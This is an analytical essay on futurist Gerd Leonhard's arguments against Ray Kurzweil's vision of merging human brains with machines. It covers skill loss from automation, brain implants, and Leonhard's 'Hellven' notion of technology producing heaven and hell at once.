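# Gerd Leonhard's critique of transhumanism and the singularity, and his idea of "Hellven"

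## Leonhard and the vision he opposes

Gerd Leonhard is a German futurist and keynote speaker who argues that people should use fast-improving technology without merging with it. According to his entry on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he studied theology at the University of Bonn, moved to the United States in 1982, attended the Berklee College of Music, and then worked for twelve years as a guitarist, composer and producer. He later ran digital-music start-ups in San Francisco. IAPP's speaker profile, *Gerd Leonhard*, dates his turn to futurism to 2002, when he returned to Europe after the dot-com crash. He now lives in Zurich, and *Gerd's Story*, on his own site, lists more than 2,000 speaking engagements and five books. The best known is *Technology vs. Humanity* (2016), which he calls a "spirited manifesto rather than a guidebook". Its technical forecast relies heavily on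 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google and whose conclusions Leonhard argues against for much of the book.

### Transhumanism and the singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) recounts how a movement formed around the idea in California in the 1980s. Its members hoped variously for longer lives, bodies frozen for later revival, or minds running on computers. Farman reports a distinction between "carbon-based" transhumanism, which concentrates on enhancing the living body, and a "silicon-based" kind, which looks to machine intelligence. A person can want a cure for ageing without having any opinion about thinking machines. Leonhard welcomes an end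 to disease but finds the wish to end death bizarre, and he directs most of his criticism at the silicon-based kind.

The singularity, by contrast, is a forecast. Kurzweil uses the word for a point around 2045 when machine intelligence, merged with ours, transforms human life beyond recognition. The term comes from mathematics, where a function such as 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge borrowed it before Kurzweil did, and in 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and, shortly afterwards, the end of the human era. Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind, and most of what is distinctive in his position follows from this difference.

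### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil's forecast runs on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he gives a simple model. Let $V$ be the computing power that a unit of money buys and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, $V=c_1W$, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, $dW/dt=c_2V$. Together these give $dW/dt=c_1c_2W$, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, $W=W_0e^{c_1c_2t}$. He then lets the resources that society spends on computing grow exponentially too, $N=c_3e^{c_4t}$, so that $dW/dt=c_2NV$. Now the exponent itself grows exponentially:

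$$W=W_0\exp\left(\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}e^{c_4t}\right)$$

Nothing in this formula ever becomes infinite. Kurzweil notes that a stronger assumption, $dW/dt=W^2$, would produce a true mathematical singularity at a finite date. He sets it aside because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for change too fast for an unaided mind to follow.

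The algebra is fine, but the argument depends on the second assumption, that better computers add to know-how in strict proportion. Kurzweil supports it with history, saying that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it, and every year by 2005. His later figures show continued exponential growth but not the further acceleration. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book came out, and he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. Yearly doubling over the same period of roughly eighteen years would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 260,000, and a double exponential would have multiplied it by more.

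Kurzweil has always held that a mind requires more than cheap computing. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls computer capacity an enabling factor and treats software as a separate problem. He expected researchers to solve it by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and working out its methods, which would give them effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, a date he first gave in 1999 and has kept. In the test, human judges question a machine and a person by text and try to tell which is which. He considers the test demanding because he thinks a machine able to pass it would already outdo the best people in most fields, and would have to hide this to seem human, for example by not solving every mathematical problem instantly.

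Kurzweil's predictions about what follows human-level machines matter most for his disagreement with Leonhard. In the question-and-answer text for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the arrival of such machines "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. In 2005 he expected the connection to be made by nanobots, robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries. The 2024 book describes brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, adding layers of virtual neurons on top of the biological ones. The added layers would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones at first, and millions of times by 2045.

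Kurzweil also explains why people would agree to merge with machines. He considers biological intelligence effectively fixed in size, because a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections, and those connections are slow. Machine intelligence, meanwhile, keeps doubling. He concludes that the best thinking on the planet will eventually be nonbiological, and that the open question is whether it will belong to us or to something else. He remarks that some people want to remain unenhanced and still keep their place at the top of the intellectual food chain, and he thinks they cannot have both. Merging, in his view, would make AI an extension of the person instead of a competitor. He expects people to get there through many small steps, each modest and apparently harmless, rather than through a single choice.

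Kurzweil also denies that the merged person would be less human. He writes that critics who fear a loss of humanity are picturing today's machines, which lack the subtlety of living things. The technology he has in mind would match and then exceed the best human traits, including emotional and moral intelligence. He also defines humans by their habit of going beyond their limits, which would make merging more in character for the species than refusing to. In a line from the 2024 book, collected among Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he says that our ancestors became human the last time they gained more neocortex, two million years ago, and he expects a comparable leap from the next addition.

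This position is stronger than the caricature of a man who wants to be a robot, but some parts of it are better supported than others. The law of accelerating returns concerns the price of computing. It gives no direct reason to think that surgeons or nanobots can safely wire a healthy brain to a data centre. Miles, in *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us 'Godlike'*, put the idea to several scientists, including the Johns Hopkins neuroscientist David Linden, who thought the 2030s premature. He said a nanobot in the brain would need a power source, and would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and avoid damaging the proteins and sugars packed into the tiny spaces between neurons. Cheaper chips don't reduce any of these difficulties. The position also depends on its definition of "human". If being human just means exceeding limits, no enhancement could count as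 a loss of humanity, and the critics' objection fails by definition before anyone has examined it.

Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that humanity may not survive if it fails to meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges of these technologies. He still opposes giving the technologies up, because he thinks a ban would forfeit large benefits and drive development underground, leaving responsible scientists without the tools to defend against misuse.

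### The "godlike" remark

Leonhard introduces Kurzweil through a talk from late 2015 at Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil co-founded. Kurzweil told the audience that evolution is a spiritual process that brings us closer to God, and concluded, "So we're going to expand the brain's neocortex and become more godlike."

Kurzweil had explained this idea ten years earlier, in the question-and-answer text, and without that explanation it sounds like a bid for power. As he reads them, religious traditions agree that God has unlimited intelligence, knowledge, creativity, beauty and love. He argued that evolution produces more of each, and so moves towards that ideal without ever reaching it. When accused of playing God, he answered that he was trying to play a human, since solving problems is what humans do well.

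In the 2015 talk, Kurzweil also made his most direct claim that merging makes people more themselves. He said that all human brains now share a very similar architecture because they have to fit inside a head. Without that limit, they could become more different from one another. Someone devoted to one kind of music could explore it far more deeply than anyone can today, and the result, as Miles reports his words, would be "far greater individuality, not less". He also expected people to become funnier and better at expressing love. As an example, he imagined seeing Google's co-founder Larry Page approaching and wanting to say something clever. He would need a billion neocortex modules within two seconds, more than the 300 million in his own brain, and would be able to draw them from the cloud.

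In *Preparing for the Singularity*, an excerpt from his book, Leonhard quotes the passage about God and answers that, God or no God, the exchange would be a downgrade. He keeps Kurzweil's mention of beauty and love but unfortunately leaves out the argument about individuality, which Kurzweil gave at the same event in reply to the same worry that Leonhard goes on to press.

### How accurate is Leonhard's summary?

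Leonhard writes that Kurzweil predicts computers will surpass the processing power of one human brain by 2025, and that a single computer may match all human brains combined by 2050. Both dates are close to those in Kurzweil's 2005 appendix, which assumes that a brain performs about $10^{16}$ calculations per second and that the human race amounts to ten billion brains, or $10^{26}$ calculations per second. Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

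This omits the $1,000 price. Kurzweil was forecasting the computing power an ordinary buyer could afford. Without the price, the first date is much too late, because he expected supercomputers to match one brain by about 2010.

Leonhard's description of the Singularity is looser, and this affects his argument. He calls it the moment when computers surpass human brains in computing power. In *Technology Could Bring Heaven on Earth, or Create Hell*, a January 2016 interview with Pellissier, he likewise named the arrival of a single computer with a brain's processing power as the key event, and expected it even before 2025. By Kurzweil's figures, this has already happened. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits a 2023 Google Cloud machine with about $2.6\times10^{19}$ operations per second, which exceeds both his usual estimate for the brain and his stricter estimate of $10^{19}$ for simulating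 every neuron in detail. He still places the Singularity in 2045 because he uses the term for the merger and the speed of change that follows.

The emphasis on hardware comes from Kurzweil himself, though. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, finds that the 2045 date rests largely on extrapolating hardware and on a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. The appendix supports this. Kurzweil puts annual spending on computing at about a trillion dollars, a billion times $1,000. If $1,000 buys the computing equivalent of the human race around 2049, a year's spending buys a billion times that. This nearly matches his description of 2045 as the year when the machine intelligence created will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. So Leonhard is roughly right about how Kurzweil reaches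 his date, but wrong about what Kurzweil thinks will happen then.

Kurzweil's accuracy as a forecaster is disputed. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), some independent estimates were much lower. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI in about 2029, the Hungarian outlet itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia*. That date no longer looks extreme, because by his account forecasts on the site Metaculus had converged on it by May 2022 and have since dipped as low as 2026. Some remain sceptical. The economist John Quiggin wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026) that superhuman AI, a higher bar than human-level AI, is like fusion power in being twenty years away.

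Unlike those sceptics, Leonhard accepts that technology improves exponentially. In 2016 he listed bulky chips, slow networks and an inadequate electricity grid as obstacles to Kurzweil's vision, but called them temporary. Unlike Kurzweil, he doubts that machines will become conscious, but he thinks brain implants and other close couplings of people and machines are likely to arrive soon. Because he largely accepts the forecast but rejects the goal, he can't rely on an objection like Linden's, that the engineering is much harder than Kurzweil supposes, and needs a reason to refuse implants even if they work.

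## Leonhard's case against merging with machines

Leonhard sums up his objection to merging with machines in a slogan, "embrace technology but don't become it". He was already calling it his key message in the January 2016 interview with Pellissier, and he was still using it nearly ten years later. In Siemens' *The Good Future of AI is Human Augmentation, Not Replacement* (2025), he explains that people embrace technology to become better humans, "not to replace ourselves". He never sets out his case in steps, but his writings and interviews contain at least four arguments for it, which he tends to mix. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can reject one and keep another.

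### The bad bargain

In the first chapter of his book, which the executive-search association AESC reprinted, Leonhard describes merging as trading humanness for the possibility of unlimited nonbiological intelligence. He calls this "a very bad bargain, a downgrade rather than an upgrade". His argument assumes that merging costs people their humanness and that humanness is worth more than any amount of added intelligence. Many readers will grant the second premise, since giving up the capacity to love anybody for a vastly higher IQ would be a bad trade. The first premise is harder to grant, because Kurzweil denies that merging involves such a trade.

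Leonhard defended that premise most directly in a 2018 article on brain implants, which he excerpts in *My latest contribution to The Next Web*. He writes that he wouldn't stand in line for an implant because it would take away too much of what makes him who he is, including serendipity, surprise, mystery and free will. He asks how anyone could keep these with superintelligent machines connected directly to the mind, but the question has possible answers. Surprise and mystery depend on not kning things, and a mind with a million times the capacity would still be ignorant of a great deal. Mathematicians know far more mathematics than children do and haven't run out of puzzles. Free will is a more serious worry, since a device that can alter brain activity might alter what its owner wants. That would depend on the device's design and who controls it, so it is a reason to fear some implants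 but not yet a reason to reject merging itself.

He came closer to describing a mechanism in 2019, in comments he reposted as *'Merging man and machine doesn't come without consequences'*. He predicted that cyborgs would stop doing "anything slow and inefficient", and he called that dehumanising. His prediction is plausible. Someone who could absorb a novel in a second would have little reason to spend a week reading it, and would lose any value that came from spending the week, even though they could still read. But Leonhard doesn't show that merging must crowd out some of what he values. People still run marathons although they have cars, and they still play chess although computers beat them easily.

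He also concedes that almost everybody would want superhuman powers, so if merging is a downgrade, he needs to explain why most people would choose it by mistake. His 2019 comments suggest one explanation. Leonhard expected the rich to augment themselves and the unaugmented to become "useless in comparison". Each person might then have good reason to augment because others were doing so, even if everyone would have been better off had nobody started. Economists make the same argument about arms races. It works well for benefits that come from outcompeting other people, but less well for a benefit like a better memory, which is worth having even if everyone else has one too. Leonhard (2022) said it was neither fair nor a good idea to make transhumanism "the new standard". His argument that it would be unfair is decent, but his argument that merging would be bad for the person who merges still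 rests on the unproved first premise.

### What machines lack

Leonhard's second argument is that people have traits that machines lack, which he calls "androrithms" in contrast to algorithms. In *What are androrithms*, he lists empathy, compassion, creativity and storytelling. He also includes mystery, serendipity, mistakes and secrets, which he expects to become relics. He suggests protecting these quirks much as countries protect land in national parks.

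The list mixes abilities, such as empathy, with conditions of life, such as mystery. By the 2025 Siemens interview, Leonhard had dropped the relics and added imagination, intuition, common sense, design thinking and negotiation, all of which are abilities useful to an employer. This makes the idea easier to sell to a business audience but weaker as an objection to merging, because machines might come to match these abilities, whereas secrets and mistakes survive only if people leave room for them, however capable machines become.

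Leonhard's case rests mainly on two comparisons between people and computers. In *Explore the key messages in Gerd Leonhard's book 'Technology vs Humanity'*, his own guide to the book, he writes that a supercomputer can win at chess or Go but can't really follow a two-year-old. He adds that a person who meets him in a hallway gets a basic understanding of him in an average of 1.4 seconds, without a word spoken. He says a computer still doesn't understand his values and feelings after taking in seven years of his browsing and social-media history, which he estimates at 200 million data points.

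The toddler comparison described the machines of 2016, and Leonhard himself included the word "currently". The hallway comparison is unfair to the computer. The person in the hallway sees a face and a posture and has to reach only "some kind of basic understanding", while the computer gets a list of web pages and has to grasp Leonhard's values, ethics and feelings. A stranger wouldn't grasp those in 1.4 seconds either, and first impressions are often wrong.

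Leonhard also holds that even a perfect imitation would fall short, so his case doesn't depend on these comparisons. He told Siemens that machines will simulate emotion properly "sooner or later" but can't actually be emotional. In the book, he uses the German philosophical term *Dasein* to say that machines can never exist in the world as people do.

This use of the word *Dasein* comes from Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger* explains that the word means existence in ordinary German, and that he used it for human beings in so far as they have an understanding of being. Unlike a stone, which has properties, or a hammer, which has a use, a person has possibilities, and her own existence is at stake for her. She can be a mother or a poet, take responsibility for her life or drift along doing what anyone would do, or decide not to go on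 living.

It is reasonable to doubt that a chatbot has anything at stake in this sense. Leonhard's "never" is harder to defend, and Heidegger doesn't support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left open whether some non-human beings share our kind of being. Leonhard has since weakened the claim. In a mid-2026 interview, 4liberty.eu's *Tech for Humanity with Gerd Leonhard*, he says that machines do not exist and only simulate existence. He later says that people could probably teach a machine to be conscious eventually, but shouldn't want to, because they would quickly lose control. This warning is about the consequences of conscious machines and leaves open what machines can be.

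If no machine will ever have Dasein, that is a strong objection to replacing a person with a digital copy, since the copy would only imitate someone who was gone. It is a much weaker objection to an implant, because the person already has Dasein and would keep it after surgery. Leonhard could use Kurzweil's own numbers to extend the objection to implants. If the added layers of a merged mind have millions of times the capacity of the biological ones, and nothing in those layers is ever experienced, then the person would experience almost none of their own thinking. I think this is the best version of the argument, but Leonhard doesn't make it. Kurzweil could reply that much of ordinary thinking is already unconscious and nobody feels less human for it.

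### Hiding death

Leonhard introduces his third argument in the first chapter by setting two quotations side by side. One is from the "protagonist" Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who ran for US president in 2016, and the other is from the "humanist" Jesse Bailey, a philosopher.

The Istvan passage is a speech from his novel *The Transhumanist Wager*. It declares that the transhumanist code will inevitably rise, and calls on society to put its resources into technology, education and "the strongest of our society". The speech doesn't mention living forever, but the novel does. Istvan (2013) explains in *Death is Not Destiny* that his hero, Jethro Knights, nearly steps on a landmine in a war zone, as Istvan himself did in Vietnam, and concludes that every human in this century must choose between dying eventually and trying to live indefinitely. Anyone who chooses to live should start at once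 and use every tool that science offers. Bailey's essay about death addresses that position, but Leonhard uses it to answer a speech about historical inevitability, so the two sides of his debate address different questions.

Bailey (2014), in *Enframing the Flesh*, starts from Heidegger's claim that technology is a way of seeing before it is a set of devices. In this way of seeing, which Heidegger called "enframing", things appear as stock waiting for use, so a forest is seen as lumber and the Rhine as electric power. People mostly don't notice that they see things this way, because they do and think what everyone around them does. Heidegger thought anxiety about death can shake a person out of it. Nobody else can do a person's dying for them, so facing death makes them recognize that their life is their own and that they have to choose what to do with it. He called a life owned in this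 way "authentic".

Bailey argues that transhumanism threatens this awakening. If a body can last for centuries, or a mind can move into another body, death starts to look like a fault in equipment we own. We no longer have to face it as our own death, and we lose the one experience that could have shown us that we were treating everything, including ourselves, as equipment. Bailey adds that people would buy their bodies and traits from companies, which would make them consumers of identity. He expects this to produce conformity, and compares the freedom they would have to choosing between two clothing chains. This part of his argument directly answers Kurzweil's claim that merged people would become more individual, and Leonhard left it out although he needed such an answer.

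Bailey partly admits a difficulty with this argument. He grants that technology can hide human finitude but cannot abolish it. Someone with a 500-year body can still fall off a cliff, and still has to give up one life to lead another. On some readings described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heidegger used "death" to mean this second kind of limit rather than the event that ends a person's life. If so, the danger lies in how long-lived people would come to think about themselves. That is a psychological prediction, and Bailey offers no evidence that they would think about death less than people do now. He says himself that most people already avoid the subject, and that religion has traditionally helped them do so.

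The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Leonhard's position. Leonhard wants people to use technology "as a tool and not as a purpose". Bailey, following Heidegger, thinks that treating technology as a set of tools we can freely pick up or put down misunderstands it, so he would regard the slogan as part of the problem. And if life extension is harmful because it hides death, it isn't clear why curing cancer, which Leonhard welcomes, is harmless, since it also lets people put off thinking about death. Leonhard doesn't address either point. His 2015 post *Some notes on Heidegger, Technology and Transhumanism* copies out passages from Bailey's paper, which he calls powerful, and adds no argument of his own. The book does little more with them. The argument also counts against uploading and very long lives but not brain implants, since a person with an implant and an ordinary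 lifespan has as much reason to think about death as anyone.

### Dependence

The fourth argument, which I think is his best, requires no theory of human nature. In his guide to the book, Leonhard asks who would turn down the powers that come with connecting a brain directly to the cloud. He warns that if people accept the connection as "the new normal", they may quickly become unable to function without it. His reasoning is that people lose skills they hand over to machines, and that a society used to a device stops making it possible to live without one.

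He illustrates the first claim with navigation and flying. He says many people no longer try to learn the layout of their own city because Google Maps will always direct them. He also says, without citing a source, that the average airline pilot spends less than three minutes of a flight actually flying. When the automation fails, the crew may have less than 45 seconds to understand the situation and make the right decision. He told 4liberty.eu in 2026, "When you stop using things, you start losing things." He added that effort matters because the process yields the result, so a child who never learns handwriting misses some of the mental development that comes with it.

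Recent research gives this some support. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help spot bowel growths. Doctors then used the AI in some colonoscopies but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced specialists, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

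*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) avoids that problem by using a randomised experiment. It had 52 software developers complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster either. But those who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who simply had it write the code.

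The results from the clinics are evidence that people can lose a skill, and the programming experiment is evidence that they can fail to learn one. Both effects are far smaller than the inability to function that Leonhard predicted. A fall of six percentage points is serious for the patients whose growths go unnoticed, but the doctors could still do the job. The experiment also suggests that the damage is partly avoidable, which fits Leonhard's advice better than his alarm. Airlines similarly make pilots practise emergencies in simulators to maintain their skills.

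The claim about refusal is harder to test, and the translation example explains it best. Leonhard expects machine translation to become nearly perfect and wants people to use it. He also wants schools to keep teaching languages, because he thinks talking to someone directly is entirely different from talking through an app. If schools stopped, the first generation with translation apps could still talk to foreigners without them, but the next generation couldn't, even though nobody had forbidden it. A brain-cloud link could become hard to refuse in the same way once schools, employers and examiners assume that everyone has one. Kurzweil doesn't really dispute this. He thinks people who stay unenhanced will fall behind, and he considers that a reason to merge.

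An obvious reply is that people have always depended on their tools. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that humans became cyborgs of a sort when they began to write. Bailey answers that a blind person's cane becomes almost part of the hand through the user's own practice, whereas a company designs a cybernetic attachment, sells it and decides how it relates its owner to the world. This distinction helps Leonhard's case. Depending on a device, as people depend on glasses, is no great evil by itself, but it becomes one when the user cannot judge what the device is doing, cannot do without it and has no say over it.

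### Where he draws the line

Leonhard accepts some uses of technology inside the body. In the guide he says we should pursue gene editing that may one day defeat cancer, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease, but should "probably not" use the same technology to program babies, re-program humanity or create human-machine hybrids. He seems to be drawing the familiar distinction between therapy, which treats illness or injury, and enhancement, which raises the abilities of a healthy person.

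That can't be his whole principle, because he approves of many enhancements. Translation software gives a healthy person an ability she never had, and in the Siemens interview he recommends this kind of augmentation as one of the best uses of AI. He seems to hold that enhancement is fine as long as it stays outside the body and people keep the underlying skill, and that anything that becomes part of a person needs a medical reason. This is a workable rule of thumb, but it fails for embryos. Editing an embryo to remove the gene for a fatal disease is therapy, and it is also programming a baby. An edit to an embryo can also pass to all its descendants, unlike an edit to a cancer patient's blood cells, which dies with the patient. Leonhard could use that difference to defend his line, but he doesn't mention it.

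Brain-computer interfaces are a better test, since the same device could serve a patient or a healthy customer. As of 2026, they are medical and experimental. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, reports that at least 13 people had received the 1,024-electrode implant made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Surgeons place it only in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement, and recipients have used it to move robotic hands and play computer games. According to Current Affairs' *Don't Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull*, Neuralink's trial aims to let people with paralysis operate phones and computers by thought, and 10,000 people were on the waiting list. *Brain-Computer Interfaces Just Had Their Biggest Week. You Missed It*, a newsletter item from The Digital Speaker, reports that two people with paralysis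 typed 22 words a minute at home in work by the academic BrainGate team.

None of Leonhard's four arguments has much force for such a patient. Using the device to answer a friend's message doesn't make her less human, and it gives her back some of her ordinary life. The device doesn't think for her or hide her mortality. She does depend on it, perhaps completely, but the harm in Leonhard's dependence argument comes from letting a working skill decay, and she had already lost the ability the device replaces.

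Many healthy people type faster than 22 words a minute with their thumbs, so the same implant would require brain surgery and slow their writing. At present the device is not an enhancement for anyone, and Leonhard was too early when he wrote in 2017 that implants connecting brains to the internet were five to eight years away. His objection concerns a later device that adds memory or does part of the reasoning. The dependence argument applies in full to that device, because a healthy person has skills to lose and, if enough people buy it, others will find it hard to refuse.

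In TechSpot's *Transhumanism "bullshit" is hindering legit neurotech research, experts warn*, researchers insist that implants restoring speech or sight have nothing to do with augmenting healthy people. Two of them dismiss as impossible Musk's suggestion that Neuralink might one day upload memories into a robot body. The companies' plans separate treatment from augmentation less clearly. Musk announced on the last day of 2025 that Neuralink would begin mass production, and *Tech oligarchs on the brain* describes a long-term aim of moving into other brain regions, possibly even to decode subconscious processes.

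In slides for a German Ethics Council hearing, Soekadar (2025) contrasts a fusion of mind and machine, in which the technology sets the limits, with a "humanistic augmentation", in which it extends human abilities but remains the user's tool. This sounds much like Leonhard's view, but Soekadar draws the boundary elsewhere, since his distinction would permit an implant in a healthy person as long as she stayed in charge of it. Leonhard told 4liberty.eu that a brain-computer interface will probably make people superhuman very soon, and that the question is why anyone should want this and whether it would make them happier.

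That question is useful for a healthy customer, but it doesn't settle the cases between therapy and enhancement. Software updates might improve the paralysed patient's implant until she writes faster than anyone with working hands, and the implant might then begin to finish her sentences for her. At some point therapy has become enhancement, although she has had no further surgery and never decided to merge with anything. Leonhard would have to draw his line somewhere in the settings of a device she already relies on, and he gives no rule for where to draw it.

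## What "Hellven" means and what Leonhard concludes from it

Leonhard uses the word "Hellven" to describe how the same inventions could bring about something like heaven or something like hell. Because of this, he firmly believes that societies have to decide together how far technology goes, though he says little about exactly where the limits should be.

### Where the word comes from

Leonhard used the word before the book came out. In *Gerd Leonhard's Megashifts* (March 2015), a post about automation and similar trends, he wrote that these trends could be very good for people or could make the future less human, and that he had "taken to calling this dilemma 'HellVen'". The date of that sentence is slightly uncertain because the post links to an interview from January 2016, which means he edited it later. *The Internet of Things and its unintended consequences* (June 2015) is firmer evidence.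 Under the heading "Hellven challenges", Leonhard discussed the effects of putting billions of everyday devices online. He hoped for savings of 30 to 50 percent in global shipping and logistics, but feared the largest surveillance network ever built. He wrote that without rules the result would "almost certainly become hell".

By his January 2016 interview with Pellissier, Leonhard was calling the idea "the hellven meme". His example was beating cancer and then finding that genetically engineered humans had become "the new normal".

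Leonhard describes Hellven most fully in *Technology vs. Humanity*, in a passage that begins "Welcome to HellVen!" In its heaven, people may no longer have to work for a living, technology solves most problems, and everyone enjoys the abundance of a "Star Trek economy". In its hell, society is run by supercomputers, bots and super-intelligent software, "or rather, by those who own them". People who haven't augmented themselves are at best pets or a nuisance, and at worst the slaves of "a cabal of cyborg gods".

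The correction about owners matters because it makes the hell a political arrangement in which some people use machines to rule others. This fits his opening claim that relations between people and machines depend on the economic system. The heaven also has a problem, because people who never need to work will have little reason to keep up their skills. His dependence argument warns of this same danger, but he doesn't explain how people could have the abundance without losing their skills.

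In *The 2 biggest challenges of this decade* (2020), Leonhard quoted the passage again and called it "now the dominant narrative". In his August 2025 slides, *Why, and how THE GOOD FUTURE IS FEASIBLE*, he applied the word to AI, quantum computing, nuclear fusion, synthetic biology, genome editing and geoengineering. A Hellven icon illustrates *Gerd Leonhard's new 2026 Speaking Topic*, from August 2026.

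However, some recent material on his site isn't in his own words. In March 2026 he posted an AI-written comparison of his views with Kurzweil's. He disclaims it, so its definition of Hellven is poor evidence of what he means. He says he also used AI models for *How well did Gerd Leonhard do with his observations and forecasts* (2026), a check of the predictions in his book.

### A fork, a mixture or a division

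Leonhard most often uses "Hellven" to mean that the future could turn out to be either heaven or hell. In the July 2019 post *the future could be heaven or it could be hell*, he says the outcome depends on "how we GOVERN it". In *2024 Topics*, it depends on whether our tools end up dominating us.

In the 2017 guide to his book, though, Leonhard defines Hellven as "Hell+Heaven simultaneously". For example, he says that turning more of life into data can cut costs by 95 percent while destroying privacy. In the same paragraph, he describes automation as heaven for large companies but hell for their employees, and often for their customers.

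Leonhard moves between these meanings without comment, but they call for different responses. If there is a fork, people need to choose early and together, and a treaty makes sense because they might be unable to turn back. If good and bad arrive as a mixture, there is no single choice to make, so regulators have to ask of each technology whether they can remove the harm without losing the benefit. With gene editing they partly can, since a law can permit a cancer treatment and forbid designing a baby. Location tracking is harder, because the data used to route a driver around a traffic jam also reveal where the driver is.

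When technology benefits some people and harms others, the gains should be shared. When a company automates a warehouse, the total gain may be large enough to leave everyone better off, but the workers get none of it unless somebody makes the company or the state pay them. Possible remedies include taxes, retraining and a share in ownership. A treaty against superintelligence would not help these workers, because ordinary software is enough to replace them.

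The division is also a problem for Leonhard's habit of writing that "we" must choose, because people who are already in heaven have no selfish reason to change course, whereas at a fork everyone has a reason to prefer heaven. In his 2015 essay, Leonhard argued that hell is bad for business, so even the most profit-obsessed company couldn't want it. That's true of a general collapse, but in his own automation example the company does very well. His proposals therefore need some way to compel the winners, not just persuade them.

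### Four, 128 and ten percent

Leonhard uses numbers to argue that the choice is urgent. In 2016 he put technology in most fields at "around four" on an exponential curve, so that the next step would take it to eight rather than five. The guide continues the series to 128, which he describes as six steps and a roughly thirtyfold change in about ten years. The series 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 has six numbers but only five doublings, which multiply the starting value by $2^5=32$. Adding one five times would give only 9.

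He is right that people find such growth hard to imagine. In *Too much of a good thing can be a very bad thing* (2021), he says that thirty ordinary steps might take him across the street, while thirty exponential ones would take him around the globe 26 times. His figure is correct if the first step is a metre long and each later step is twice as long as the one before. The total is then $2^{30}-1$ metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres, which is nearly 27 times the Earth's circumference.

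But Leonhard doesn't say what the "four" measures, and without a unit it can't show that 2016 was a "pivot point". An exponential curve doubles at regular intervals, and where it appears to bend depends on the graph's scale. In a unit a thousand times larger, his four would be 0.004, in the range where he says change is hard to notice. His dates are also inconsistent. Five doublings in ten years means one every two years, so a four in 2016 should have become about 23 by May 2021. But in an essay he published that month, he described the world as still leaping "from 4 to 8 to 16" and "just now crossing that magic line".

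Leonhard also says in the book that 90 percent of technology's possibilities could turn out well and that 10 percent might already be troublesome. He would like to improve this to 98 and 2, and warns that the bad share could quickly reach 50 percent or more. In the guide, the 90/10 split describes his mood, "90% positive and 10% worried". In an undated slide deck, *The key future issues impacting corporate innovation by 2020*, it is between "90% opportunity" and "10% challenge". He gives no source for any version, and the numbers are best read as illustrations.

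Even as an illustration, the warning needs a reason for the harms to grow faster than the benefits, and exponential growth alone doesn't provide one. Suppose the benefits start at 90 and the harms at 10, and both grow by a factor of 32. They become 2,880 and 320, and the harms are still a tenth of the total. To reach half, the harms would have to grow by a factor of 288 while the benefits grew by 32. Leonhard gives a possible reason in the 2021 essay, where he compares technology companies to the fossil-fuel industry. A company that collects the profits from an invention and leaves the public to deal with its side effects has little incentive to limit them.

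He could also make a stronger argument that doesn't need the share of harm to rise. A society might cope with 10 units of harm and break under 320, however large the benefits had become. Some harms can't be offset because they leave nobody to enjoy the benefits. A split of 98 to 2 would be terrible if the 2 percent included losing control of the world to machines.

### "Mission control for humanity"

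Leonhard calls himself a "hopeful optimist" in *Read Gerd's latest piece for Forbes* (2019), and in the book he promises to explain why he thinks the dystopia is unlikely. In the guide, however, he says the worst case is unlikely if people can "finally start to collaborate" on a global set of digital ethics. Since he also thinks having no rules will almost certainly lead to hell, he is in effect predicting that governments will act.

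He has more reason to doubt this part of the forecast than any other. He told Müller (2025), in *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät*, that technology can already solve most practical problems, including energy and cancer, but that people don't manage to agree and work together. He expected that they would probably take the dangers of AI seriously only after a major accident, such as a financial crash lasting weeks.

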